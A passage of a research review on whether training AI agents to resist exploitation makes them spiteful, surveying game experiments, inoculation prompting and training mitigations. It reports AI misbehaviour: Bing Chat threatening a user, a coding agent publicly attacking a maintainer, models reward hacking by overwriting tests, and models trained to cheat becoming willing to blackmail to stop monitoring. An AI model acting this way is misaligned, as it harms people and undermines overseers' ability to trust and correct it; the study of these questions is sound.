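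All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The price also affected the models less, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people in this respect. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

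A divider who splits the points 16–14 keeps one point more than an equal share and loses all 16 if the observer punishes him. The game offered no smaller penalty, but the models chose to punish when they could have done nothing.

This is the best evidence here that language models will punish when they have nothing to gain from it, but it isn't clear that they valued the harm. They may have been applying a rule that unfairness deserves punishment, and the divider had been unfair to someone other than the observer. Points in a prompt may also mean little to a model, in which case giving up even 9 out of 10 isn't a large sacrifice.

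Liu and colleagues found that asking participants to report their emotions during the task made both people and models punish more. The effect was larger in three of the four models than in people.

Some models penalise others who have done nothing wrong. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game in which players could pay to sanction each other after seeing everyone's contributions. The models sanctioned the highest contributors. Those with the strongest tendency to do this did it from the first round, when there were no earlier sanctions to avenge. The name given to the sanction didn't explain the behaviour either.

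Sanctions raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, whereas the models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. A tester who looked only at the penalties these models imposed after being sanctioned might wrongly conclude that the models were taking revenge.

### Are the hardest models to exploit also the harshest?

Existing studies measure either how much an exploiter gains or how long a model punishes a partner who has stopped cheating. Answering this question would take an experiment that measured both in the same models.

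GPT-5.6 Sol was the hardest model to exploit in the contracting study, but its partners never gave it a chance to forgive. Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 that chance, in a game where forgiving lowered its score. Anwar and Georgalos measured how long GPT-5.2 kept defecting against people, but tested no other model. Qwen's cooperation dropped the most in Jung and colleagues' experiments, but that measure covers only the next round.

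There is better evidence on which models fail to protect themselves. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents split a restaurant bill equally in each of ten rounds. Each agent announced whether it would order a cheap or an expensive meal, then made its real choice in private. An expensive meal is always better for the agent that orders it, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

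| Group | Average payoff of the single agent | Average payoff of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama-4-Maverick, four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama-4-Maverick, four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude Opus 4.6, four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered expensive ones. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing from everyone else.

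However, in groups of five copies of the same model, Llama agents earned 2.99 each, almost the maximum for a cooperative group, while GPT-5.2 agents, which were harder to exploit, earned 2.00. These results don't measure punishment either, since an expensive order is the selfish choice whatever the others have done.

How easily a model can be exploited also depends on the method of attack. GPT-5 nano, for example, gave up coins because it accepted false claims about the rules. That weakness is largely separate from how it responds to an obvious defection.

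### How much the prompt matters

A model's behaviour can change drastically with details that a researcher might consider irrelevant. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times with each version.

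When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about the same in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2.

The format also affected whether GPT-5.2 exploited a partner that always cooperated. It earned 2.00 more points a round with the table than with the paragraph. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the two-point gap means that the model exploited its partner in every round with the table and never with the paragraph.

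Describing the game in moral terms made the models more cooperative. The format of the game's history mattered much less, usually changing cooperation by under 10 percentage points.

The amount of history may matter more than its format. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall makes language models less cooperative. In one of its examples, Llama-4-Scout was shown only two past rounds and weighed the immediate gain from undercutting its partner against the possible punishment. When shown 80 rounds, the same model summarized the whole history as a stable pattern of cooperation and referred to tit-for-tat.

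In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models defected more when all the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size. Switching the prompt from English to Vietnamese often reversed the results, so models that did well in one language did badly in the other.

These studies mostly measured overall cooperation, so they don't show how much a model's response to a betrayal changes with the prompt. A claim that a model is "unforgiving" should be tested with several versions of the prompt. Akata and colleagues did some of this testing for GPT-4.

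### Tests that would separate the motives

Such tests need a penalty separate from defection, like the one in Crockett and colleagues' experiment. For example, after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up points to penalize its partner, who would lose three points for each one given up.

A tester can change the circumstances so that the penalty is no longer useful:

| Test | Set-up | Firm agent | Vengeful agent |
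|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | The partner defects in a round that both players know is the last | Buys no penalty | Buys a penalty |
| Unseen penalty | The partner will never learn that anyone took its points | Buys no penalty | Buys about as much as when the partner will know |
| Partner that can't change | The partner has irrevocably chosen to defect in every remaining round | Defects, but buys no penalty | Defects and buys penalties |
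| Amends | The partner repays the loss and cooperates again | Soon returns to cooperation | Keeps buying penalties |
| Rising price | Each point of harm costs more | Stops once the price exceeds the value of the cooperation it could win back | May keep paying when there is no cooperation to win back |

A vengeful agent may also care about deterrence, so it may punish less when the penalty would deter no one. Unlike an agent that punishes only to deter, it doesn't stop punishing entirely.

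In the last-round and unseen-penalty tests, the agent must know that no future partner will learn what it did, because otherwise it has a reason to protect its reputation. Jung and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated 12 percentage points more often in one-shot games when future partners would see their choice, compared with 4 points for the other models. But defection was the profitable choice in those games, so defecting in private is not evidence of a wish to punish.

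The partner that can't change its behavior should have chosen that behavior freely, because a vengeful agent might not blame a simple program that has no choice.

The test for amends must define how much compensation is fair. When a player defects once, it gains 2 points and its victim loses 3. If it gives back 3 points, it ends up 1 point worse off than if it had cooperated, so no further penalty is necessary as long as the victim notices every defection. If it gives back only 1 point, it is still 1 point ahead, and a firm agent might reasonably ask for more. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports experiments on when language models apologise in the prisoner's dilemma, whether they then cooperate, and how their opponents respond. Each scenario stands alone, so the experiments can't show how long a model stays hostile after an apology.

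The number of points an agent will give up to penalize its partner is useful mainly in combination with the other tests. If a penalty would bring the partner back to cooperation for five more rounds, the agent would get 3 points a round instead of 1, so the penalty is worth up to 10 points to it. A firm agent could therefore give up quite a lot of points to impose one. In the last round, a penalty gains a firm agent nothing, so it shouldn't give up even a single point. The most points an agent will give up in that round is a rough measure of how much it values harming its partner.

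A tester would also need several controls:

- The agent should sometimes have the chance to penalise a partner who has done nothing wrong. If it does so equally often, it is spiteful in general or confused, not vengeful.
- In some games, chance should cause the same loss, as the computer did in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues. An agent that dislikes being behind will penalise a lucky partner too.
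- The tester should ask the agent whether it understands that the round is the last or that the penalty is secret. An agent that has misunderstood may be trying to deter.
- The wording, format and language should vary, since any of them might change the result.

Even an agent that fails all five tests might be following a crude rule to penalise defectors. A tester could check by offering it an unfamiliar way to harm the offender, such as withholding a useful warning. An agent that values the harm should take the opportunity, while a rule about buying penalties wouldn't apply. Taylor suggests checking whether different measures of the same tendency agree, and whether they predict what a model does in new situations.

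### Deployed systems

AI systems have seemed to retaliate in a few public cases outside the laboratory. In February 2023, Microsoft's newly launched chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened several users, including Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions. The chatbot told him that it wouldn't harm him unless he harmed it first, and that its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. Microsoft responded to the chatbot's erratic behaviour by limiting the length of conversations.

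Bing Chat's threats fit the pattern of retaliation, since they followed what it described as an attack on itself. But it could not carry them out, and many users were deliberately provoking it. It may also have been playing a hostile machine like those in fiction.

In the second case, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a blog post attacking him after he rejected its contribution. A public attack can damage someone's reputation, whatever caused the agent to write it.

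The agent may have been using the post as pressure to get the decision reversed. It may have been imitating people's quarrels over open-source software, or following its operator's instructions to be assertive. Or it may have tended to retaliate against people who thwarted it. The post alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

A single case can show that a deployed system is capable of something and that the safeguards around it failed to prevent it, but not how often such systems retaliate, because nobody publicises the rejections that an agent accepts politely. To learn about the motive, researchers would have to run the same agent with the same instructions many times, changing one circumstance at a time. For example, the maintainer could leave the project before the agent replies, so that attacking him could no longer get the code accepted.

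## Whether punishing in training can become a wish to harm

Reward training shapes what an agent does but doesn't determine why. An agent that punishes to deter and one that values the other side's loss earn the same reward if they punish the same partners by the same amount. A developer who rewards useful punishment could therefore end up with either kind of agent.

Macé and colleagues propose four ways in which training could produce an agent that values harm for its own sake, but they do not present them as findings. Spite could serve as a commitment device or as a proxy for reward, the agent could learn it from people, or it could come from faulty generalisation.

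### Four routes to spite

In the game of Chicken, spite can work as a commitment device. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who yields to an insistent opponent gets 0.25 while the opponent gets 1, and both get nothing if both insist. An agent that cares only about its own points therefore yields to an opponent who insists.

Suppose an agent values its own points minus s times its opponent's points. Against an opponent who insists, the agent values yielding at 0.25 − s and insisting at 0. If s is above 0.25, the agent always insists. An opponent that knows this will yield, so the spiteful agent gets 1 point. When two such agents meet, both insist and get 0 points.

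Training selects the preference for harm because it earns points, but the resulting agent wants to harm for its own sake and would still want to in situations where harming earns nothing. This differs from deterrence, in which harm is a means to an end.

The route depends on opponents knowing about the spite. If they can't detect it, they insist as often as before, and the spiteful agent only gets into more fights. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2007 in which selection doesn't favour preferences about other players when nobody can observe those preferences.

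Spite is a proxy for reward when hurting others directly improves an agent's result. Suppose a developer trains several agents and keeps whichever scores highest. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its closest rival lose 3 lowers its own score but gains 2 points on that rival, so the developer is more likely to keep it. The pressure towards spite should be weaker in a large group, where hurting one rival does little to help the agent beat the rest.

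In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so "get points" and "take points from the other player" are the same goal. An agent cannot learn from such games which of the two its developer meant, however long it trains.

An agent can also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which found that people cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge. But when people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to how bad the offence was than to whether the punishment will prevent another. A model that learned to predict these people would be more accurate if it represented them as wanting offenders to suffer.

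Models don't always copy the motive along with the behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that punishing generous contributors can be a form of retaliation in people, but that the models that did so most strongly had nothing to retaliate for. The direction of this pattern changed with the size of the model, and its strength shifted substantially with the wording of the prompt.

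In faulty generalisation, a tendency spreads beyond the situations that produced it. Human vengefulness probably began as a deterrent, yet people sometimes take revenge far out of proportion to the offence, and some religions condemn sinners to eternal torment. Macé and colleagues use eternal torment as an example of an outcome that would be hard to predict from the original selection pressure.

### Threats that training never tests

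Grim trigger shows one way training could leave excessive punishment in place. If two agents have both learned it and cooperate in every round, neither ever punishes the other, so training has no punishment to correct.

An agent's expected score in such a game is roughly

score from cooperation − p × c,

where p is the chance that something triggers the punishment and c is what carrying it out costs the punisher. When p is zero, c can be any size. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two agents that would punish for one round score 30 points each, and so do two that would punish for ever.

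Training removes threats that are too weak to deter defection, because partners that try defecting still profit. It therefore sets a minimum harshness for threats but no maximum.

Mistakes change this by making p positive. Suppose that after any defection both players defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. Ignoring further mistakes during the punishment, their average points per round in a long game are:

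| Length of punishment | 1% mistakes per move | 0.1% mistakes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| 10 rounds | 2.66 | 2.96 |
| 50 rounds | 2.00 | 2.82 |
| For ever | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training that includes mistakes therefore favours shorter punishments. The difference is large in long games but can be tiny in short ones. Over ten rounds with a 0.1% mistake rate, punishing for ever loses each player about 0.18 points out of 30, compared with 0.04 for punishing once. A learning agent could easily miss a difference of half a percent.

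Reinforcement learning produces some mistakes of its own, because agents try out random moves. But they usually do this less as training goes on, and partners that have learned to cooperate rarely set off a punishment.

Accidental defections also limit harshness only when punishing harms the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma, a punisher loses the other side's cooperation for as long as it keeps punishing. If an agent can impose fines without losing anything itself, an accidental defection gives it a chance to fine the other side but no reason to make the fine smaller.

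Stubborn defectors have a different effect. The table compares two agents whose partner defects in the first round of a ten-round game. One never cooperates again. The other cooperates in round 2 and copies its partner's last move from then on.

| Partner's behaviour after round 1 | Points for never cooperating again | Points for the forgiving response |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 9 | 8 |
| Always cooperates | 45 | 27 |
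| Plays tit-for-tat | 13 | 27 |

Holding a grudge earns an agent slightly more than forgiving does against a stubborn defector, and far more against a partner that always cooperates, because the agent is exploiting that partner. It is unprofitable only against a partner that is willing to cooperate but also retaliates. Adding defectors or repentant partners to the training games is therefore not enough to discourage grudges unless some of the repentant partners defend themselves.

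The result reverses for an agent that pays to impose separate fines. Fining a partner who will never change is a pure loss, so training with stubborn defectors should teach the agent to stop fining them.

None of this shows whether an agent wants to do harm. An agent may make an excessive threat that is never tested without wanting to harm anyone, and a spiteful agent may punish proportionately because it has no other outlet for its spite. Macé and colleagues suggest that a network might learn to "harm those who defect" more easily than it learns to work out each time whether punishment will help. This seems more likely for a small network trained from scratch than for a language model that can already reason about consequences.

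When an agent learned to punish may matter too. Macé and colleagues describe two possibilities and don't know which is closer to the truth. In one, early motivations become lasting goals, so an agent that learned "harm defectors" while most of its partners were defecting might keep that goal after they had all become cooperative. In the other, only the final reward and the network's built-in tendencies matter.

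### When narrow training spreads

The best-known evidence that training on one kind of bad behaviour can produce others comes from an experiment with computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a particular set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it.

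After training, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. When asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

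They then changed the training examples to find the cause:

- Training on secure code didn't have this effect.
- Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests.
- Neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

The last comparison is the most useful for punishment. The code was the same, but the assistant betrayed the user in one version and helped in the other. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent a model perceives behind the examples matters, as well as their content. They didn't test penalties, but if this carries over, training on a penalty that protects someone could have quite different effects from training on the same penalty imposed out of malice.

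The examples don't have to be harmful, either. Another experiment used number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, and the sequences contained many numbers such as 666 and 911. Training on these also produced misaligned answers, especially when the questions were formatted like the training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a study in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average after learning to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

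Emergent misalignment differs from vengefulness, though. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, whereas a vengeful agent targets those it believes have wronged it. Their result shows that a model can acquire malice it wasn't trained on, but not that it would become vengeful.

### Reinforcement learning gives mixed results

Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples. Agents that learn to resist exploitation mostly learn by trial and error, and bad behaviour may spread less easily with that kind of training.

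In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating (known as reward hacking). The models learned to overwrite the tests, copy the expected answers, and replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating.

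The habit carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game that the models could win by cheating. But Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broader misalignment. The models gave normal answers to the questions Betley and colleagues had used. They also scored close to zero in scenarios where they could commit sabotage or help malicious users, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of these both before and after training.

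The researchers even tried to make things worse by telling a model during training that reward hacking was terrible and evil, so that it had to disobey to earn its reward. This did not change its behaviour elsewhere.

Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on written examples instead, so they weren't immune. But nearly all the tasks involved software, and the researchers say that longer or better-tuned training might have had a stronger effect.

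A later study did find that misalignment spread. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. They also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking the law. They scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment from 0 to 1. Misalignment did not rise in this way in models that never learned to cheat.

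Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Jose and Stastny used another model, a small set of problems and a prompt that hinted at the available cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover a wide variety of cheats. They speculate that a model which repeats a few tricks may learn that it is "a reward hacker", while one that needs many may just learn a set of techniques. They admit that this explanation is partly after the fact. If it is right, a repeated prisoner's dilemma looks like the riskier kind of training, because an agent makes the same punishing move over and over.

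Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model began to make the same claim and maintained it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that hadn't been trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Other documents did link reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model hadn't connected with it before, so creating a new association was easier than breaking an old one. What a language model already associates with punishment may therefore matter a great deal.

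### Do firmness and vengefulness come as a package?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why traits might occur together. A language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to model the people and characters in that text. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about that character, so the question to ask is "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

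Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too. Training a model on that behaviour makes it more likely to take on a malicious character, including the character's other traits. Someone who writes the same code for a computer security class could be a decent person.

Marks and colleagues also cite research that found internal features for traits such as sycophancy and sarcasm, which are active when a model processes text about people with those traits. Activating these features artificially makes the assistant show the same traits.

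Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats personas as bundles of traits that occur together in training text. It says this idea fits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which would help explain why reward hacking sometimes doesn't spread to other behavior.

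If the account is right, the risk depends on who punishes in human writing, and why. Many people in books and news reports, such as referees, judges and landlords enforcing a lease, are firm without being vengeful. A model trained on their behaviour could become strict and fair. But people often describe revenge as teaching someone a lesson, so a model that learns the language of deterrence may also pick up vengefulness.

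A training example can make the punisher's character clearer by giving a reason for the punishment. "I'm ending the contract because you haven't delivered" suggests a different person from "You'll regret this." Moves in a game come without reasons, so the character the model learns depends on what it already associates with retaliation. Nobody seems to have measured those associations.

The closest evidence concerns suspicion. *Social Priors* (2026) describes an experiment with sets of documents about people who use AI. The sets differed only in the motive they gave these users, which was to help others, exploit others, pursue their own legitimate goals or just get a task done.

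Models trained on the documents about exploiters inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, versus at most 2% for the other models. They were also slower to revise this judgment when shown the user's earlier requests. Their distrust extended beyond AI users to people in general. In trust games, they predicted smaller returns and gave people less.

These models also scored higher on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and got lower ratings for their answers to the kind of questions used to detect emergent misalignment. The documents described bad behaviour by other people rather than by the model. *Social Priors* reports shifts in belief even when these documents made up only 1% of the training text.

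This is a warning for anyone who trains agents against exploiters, because such training largely teaches them that partners are often out to cheat. But an agent may be able to learn this about one game without learning it about everyone. The documents made general claims about users, whereas an agent in a game sees only how particular opponents play. A higher score on a questionnaire also doesn't show that a model would accept any loss to hurt someone.

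There is also some evidence that different kinds of social behaviour depend on the same internal mechanisms in a model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a steering vector found in a game where one player decides how much to give another. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The same vector changed how much models contributed to a common fund, how much they entrusted to a partner, and how they played as both proposer and responder in the ultimatum game. Training that makes a model less generous could therefore also change which offers it refuses, and vice versa, even if the developer meant to change only one of these behaviours.

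### What carries over from games

Developers have begun to train language models on competitive games because the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to grade the answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three zero-sum games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One small model, Qwen3-4B, improved its average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no material from those tests.

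A skill learned in a zero-sum game can therefore be useful far outside it. But the researchers tested only reasoning and performance in other games, not how the models treated people or partners, so the results don't show whether a wish to beat the other side carried over along with the ability to calculate probabilities.

More recent work has the same gap. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model on games in which some players have secret roles. Its win rate rose from 57% to 81% in the games it had trained on and from 40% to 54% in other games. These results show that the model became more skilled, but they are little evidence of whether it became more hostile.

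Training to win can make a model behave worse towards third parties. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Because deceiving the audience was a way to win, the results are evidence of ruthlessness rather than a wish to harm.

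*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) compared models' scores on personality traits before and after they played social dilemma games. When every player had the same persona, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on all four antisocial traits afterwards, often by more than 10 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B scored higher on three of the four. GPT-OSS 120b, one of the two models in which Yudelson and Ivanov saw so little misalignment, changed only by becoming more prosocial on some traits. The effect depends on the model, so a result from one shouldn't reassure the developer of another.

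Games can also teach good behaviour that carries over to other settings. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study, trained language models on games written purely in numbers, with no mention of morality, and gave extra rewards for acting according to explicit moral principles. Afterwards, the models took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments.

This happened only after repeated public goods games, where a whole group shares the benefit of each contribution, and only when the games were the right difficulty for the model. It didn't happen after two-player games of reciprocity. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of these, so much of the training designed to make agents firm may not affect their conduct elsewhere. That would be mildly reassuring about vengefulness, but hostility may spread under different conditions from moral behaviour.

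Lessons from one game can make agents perform worse in another. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, took agents through a series of increasingly complex games meant to teach them to cooperate. In a later public goods game with punishment, their payoffs were 27.4% lower. The agents could have punished too much or, just as easily, contributed too little.

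The most direct test of whether competition leads to spite remains unpublished. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the centre's researchers first studied how goals that appear early in training affect later behaviour. They then investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, makes models spiteful. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave £74,344 to a related project at the centre, led by Mia Taylor, on whether reinforcement learning is more likely to give a model a goal such as spite if its earlier training data contain more behaviour that fits the goal. As of early December 2026, the centre's list of publications includes no study of constant-sum games and spitefulness.

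Such a study would have to distinguish spite from the mistaken belief that whatever helps the other side must hurt one's own. Human negotiators often assume this even when both sides could gain, and a model that has only ever played constant-sum games might do the same. It would then turn down good deals and attack its partner because it believed this was to its own advantage. A tester could tell the difference by stating the payoffs plainly and offering the model a choice between 5 points for each player and 4 points for itself with nothing for its partner.

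## Training methods that could keep firmness and suppress vengefulness

Developers can try to prevent vengefulness by changing what training rewards, which games and examples it includes, or what a model learns from those examples. Macé and colleagues propose several changes to rewards and training data but haven't tested them. Other researchers have tested ways to make a model learn only one trait from examples that show two, but they used traits such as speaking French or giving bad medical advice, not retaliation.

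### Scores instead of rankings

An agent rewarded for beating its opponent benefits as much when the opponent loses a point as when it gains one itself. Suppose it plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner and can then give up 1 point to make the partner lose 3. The reward favors doing so, because the agent's score relative to its partner's improves by 2.

| What the agent does | Agent's points | Partner's points | Reward for winning |
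|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 30 | 30 | 0 (draw) |
| Defects throughout | 14 | 9 | +1 |
| Cooperates throughout, then buys the penalty | 29 | 27 | +1 |

If an agent is rewarded for outscoring its partner, mutual cooperation counts only as a draw, even though it earns the most points overall. The agent can win in ways that lower both players' scores, or by defecting against a partner who has cooperated. Tit-for-tat can never win under this reward because it never defects more often than its partner, so a developer who kept only winning agents would discard it.

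Researchers currently use rewards of this kind. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes training language agents on two-player conversation games that typically give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance instead. In the example, a developer could keep every agent that scores at least 25 points. The agent would then pass with either 30 or 29 points, so giving up a point to impose the penalty gains it nothing. Keeping only the top scorer among agents that play each other would still rank them, even if the scores are in points. Selecting on absolute scores also doesn't discourage exploitation, since an agent can still earn 50 points by defecting against a partner that always cooperates.

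They also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others. Suppose an agent's reward is its own points plus w times its partner's. Against a constant defector, the agent gets 5w a round for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so it defects only if w is below 1/4. The limit is lower when the exploiter has more to gain. If two agents are dividing $10 with a fallback of $2 each, an agent offered $1 gets 1 + 9w by accepting and 2 + 2w by refusing, so it refuses only if w is below 1/7.

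A small weight on the partner's points therefore discourages pointless harm and is compatible with firmness. Summing the rewards, as Piche and colleagues did, amounts to a weight of 1, which is far too high.

### Removing games and examples

In a zero-sum game, changing how agents are ranked doesn't help, because each agent gains points when the other loses them. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing such games with tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception for safety methods that depend on competition, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other.

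Developers would give up something by doing this, since training on the zero-sum games in SPIRAL improved a model's reasoning. But Liu and colleagues credit part of the benefit to features that other games could share. Players take turns, keep track of the situation, plan ahead, and learn the result only at the end. A negotiation in which both sides can gain has all of these features. Training one model on zero-sum games and another on such negotiations, then comparing their reasoning, would show how much the zero-sum payoffs contribute.

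Macé and colleagues would also remove games like Chicken from training, because these games reward spite as a form of commitment. But agents would then get less practice at standing up to bullies.

Filtering applies the same idea to examples. A developer can delete demonstrations in which people take revenge, or tell the people writing the demonstrations not to include any. If most of the useful examples contain some revenge, filtering leaves much less to train on. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, built datasets in which only 5% of examples showed a wanted trait without an unwanted one. In one dataset, the wanted trait was mentioning some history and the unwanted trait was giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. A model trained once on the clean 5% alone scored 40 out of 100 for mentioning history, compared with 82 for a model trained on a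 full-sized clean dataset.

A filter that misses some examples can also make the problem harder to detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment with ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the figure was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. An agent trained on imperfectly filtered negotiations might pass general tests and still take revenge in disputes that resemble the ones the filter missed.

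### Would less spite mean worse deals?

Macé and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposals. Competitors who see an AI as less spiteful may offer it worse deals, because they no longer expect it to fight at a loss.

They think this effect would be fairly small, because other agents may not know enough about an AI to judge how spiteful it is, or may have committed to a way of bargaining before they could find out. They also expect efforts to reduce spite to matter most when an AI has goals its developers didn't intend. People have less reason to mind if an AI like that gets a bad deal.

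The point about missing information is weaker for a commercial language model, since a competitor can buy access and run thousands of practice negotiations against it. But the competitor would learn how often the model refuses, and a model can refuse without spite, as a responder using Yudkowsky's rule does. Reducing spite would invite exploitation mainly if the training also made the model refuse less often. Macé and colleagues accept that someone has to show that their interventions don't have this kind of side effect.

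### Inoculation prompting

Selective training aims to keep a wanted trait while suppressing an unwanted one that appears in the same data. The best-known method is inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training. They can use it without cleaning the data or improving the oversight that let the bad behaviour through, which Anthropic notes can be difficult or expensive.

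Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the method with two harmless traits:

1. They took short maths problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these, picked up both habits and showed them on unrelated requests too.
2. They went back to the original model and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, leaving the questions and answers as they were.
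3. They fine-tuned the model on the modified examples.
4. They removed the instruction and gave the model ordinary requests. It answered in English, and often in capitals.

Asking for capitals during training had the opposite effect, producing a model that spoke Spanish in normal type.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model only as much as it needs to. A model that has been told to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training on a Spanish answer in capitals does little to change which language it uses in general. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model has to learn to use them from the example.

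Some follow-up experiments support this. An instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention the bad behaviour had no effect. In another test, the researchers first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. (The equivalent for capitals, with someone called Alice, worked less well.)

The method also works on more serious traits. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, all of which can cause emergent misalignment. Telling the models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

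*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used inoculation to cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in realistic reinforcement learning.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently, found that the more strongly an instruction brings out an unwanted trait before training, the more it suppresses that trait afterwards. In one test, the training answers were both playful and brief. Training with an instruction to be brief made the model almost as playful as training without it, but hardly any briefer. If an instruction is too strong and produces more of the trait than the training examples contain, training can push the trait below its original level.

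### When traits become tied to the prompt

Inoculation may work partly for a less useful reason, which is that the model learns to show a trait only when the training instruction is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by training models with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey or Venus, in place of the instruction. In several of their seven setups, the irrelevant sentence also suppressed some of what the model had learned.

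When Riché and Warncke repeated the Spanish and capitals experiment, the instruction suppressed both traits, not just the one it named. Irrelevant sentences did not do this here. Tan and colleagues had seen a milder version of the instruction's side effect in GPT-4.1. Using thousands of different wordings of the instruction brought back the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one too. Riché and Warncke still think genuine inoculation explains most of the effect when the method works well. Their experiments used fairly weak models and one training run per result.

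The suppressed trait can also return. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned again when given prompts that resembled the training instruction, including some with the opposite meaning. Training models on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

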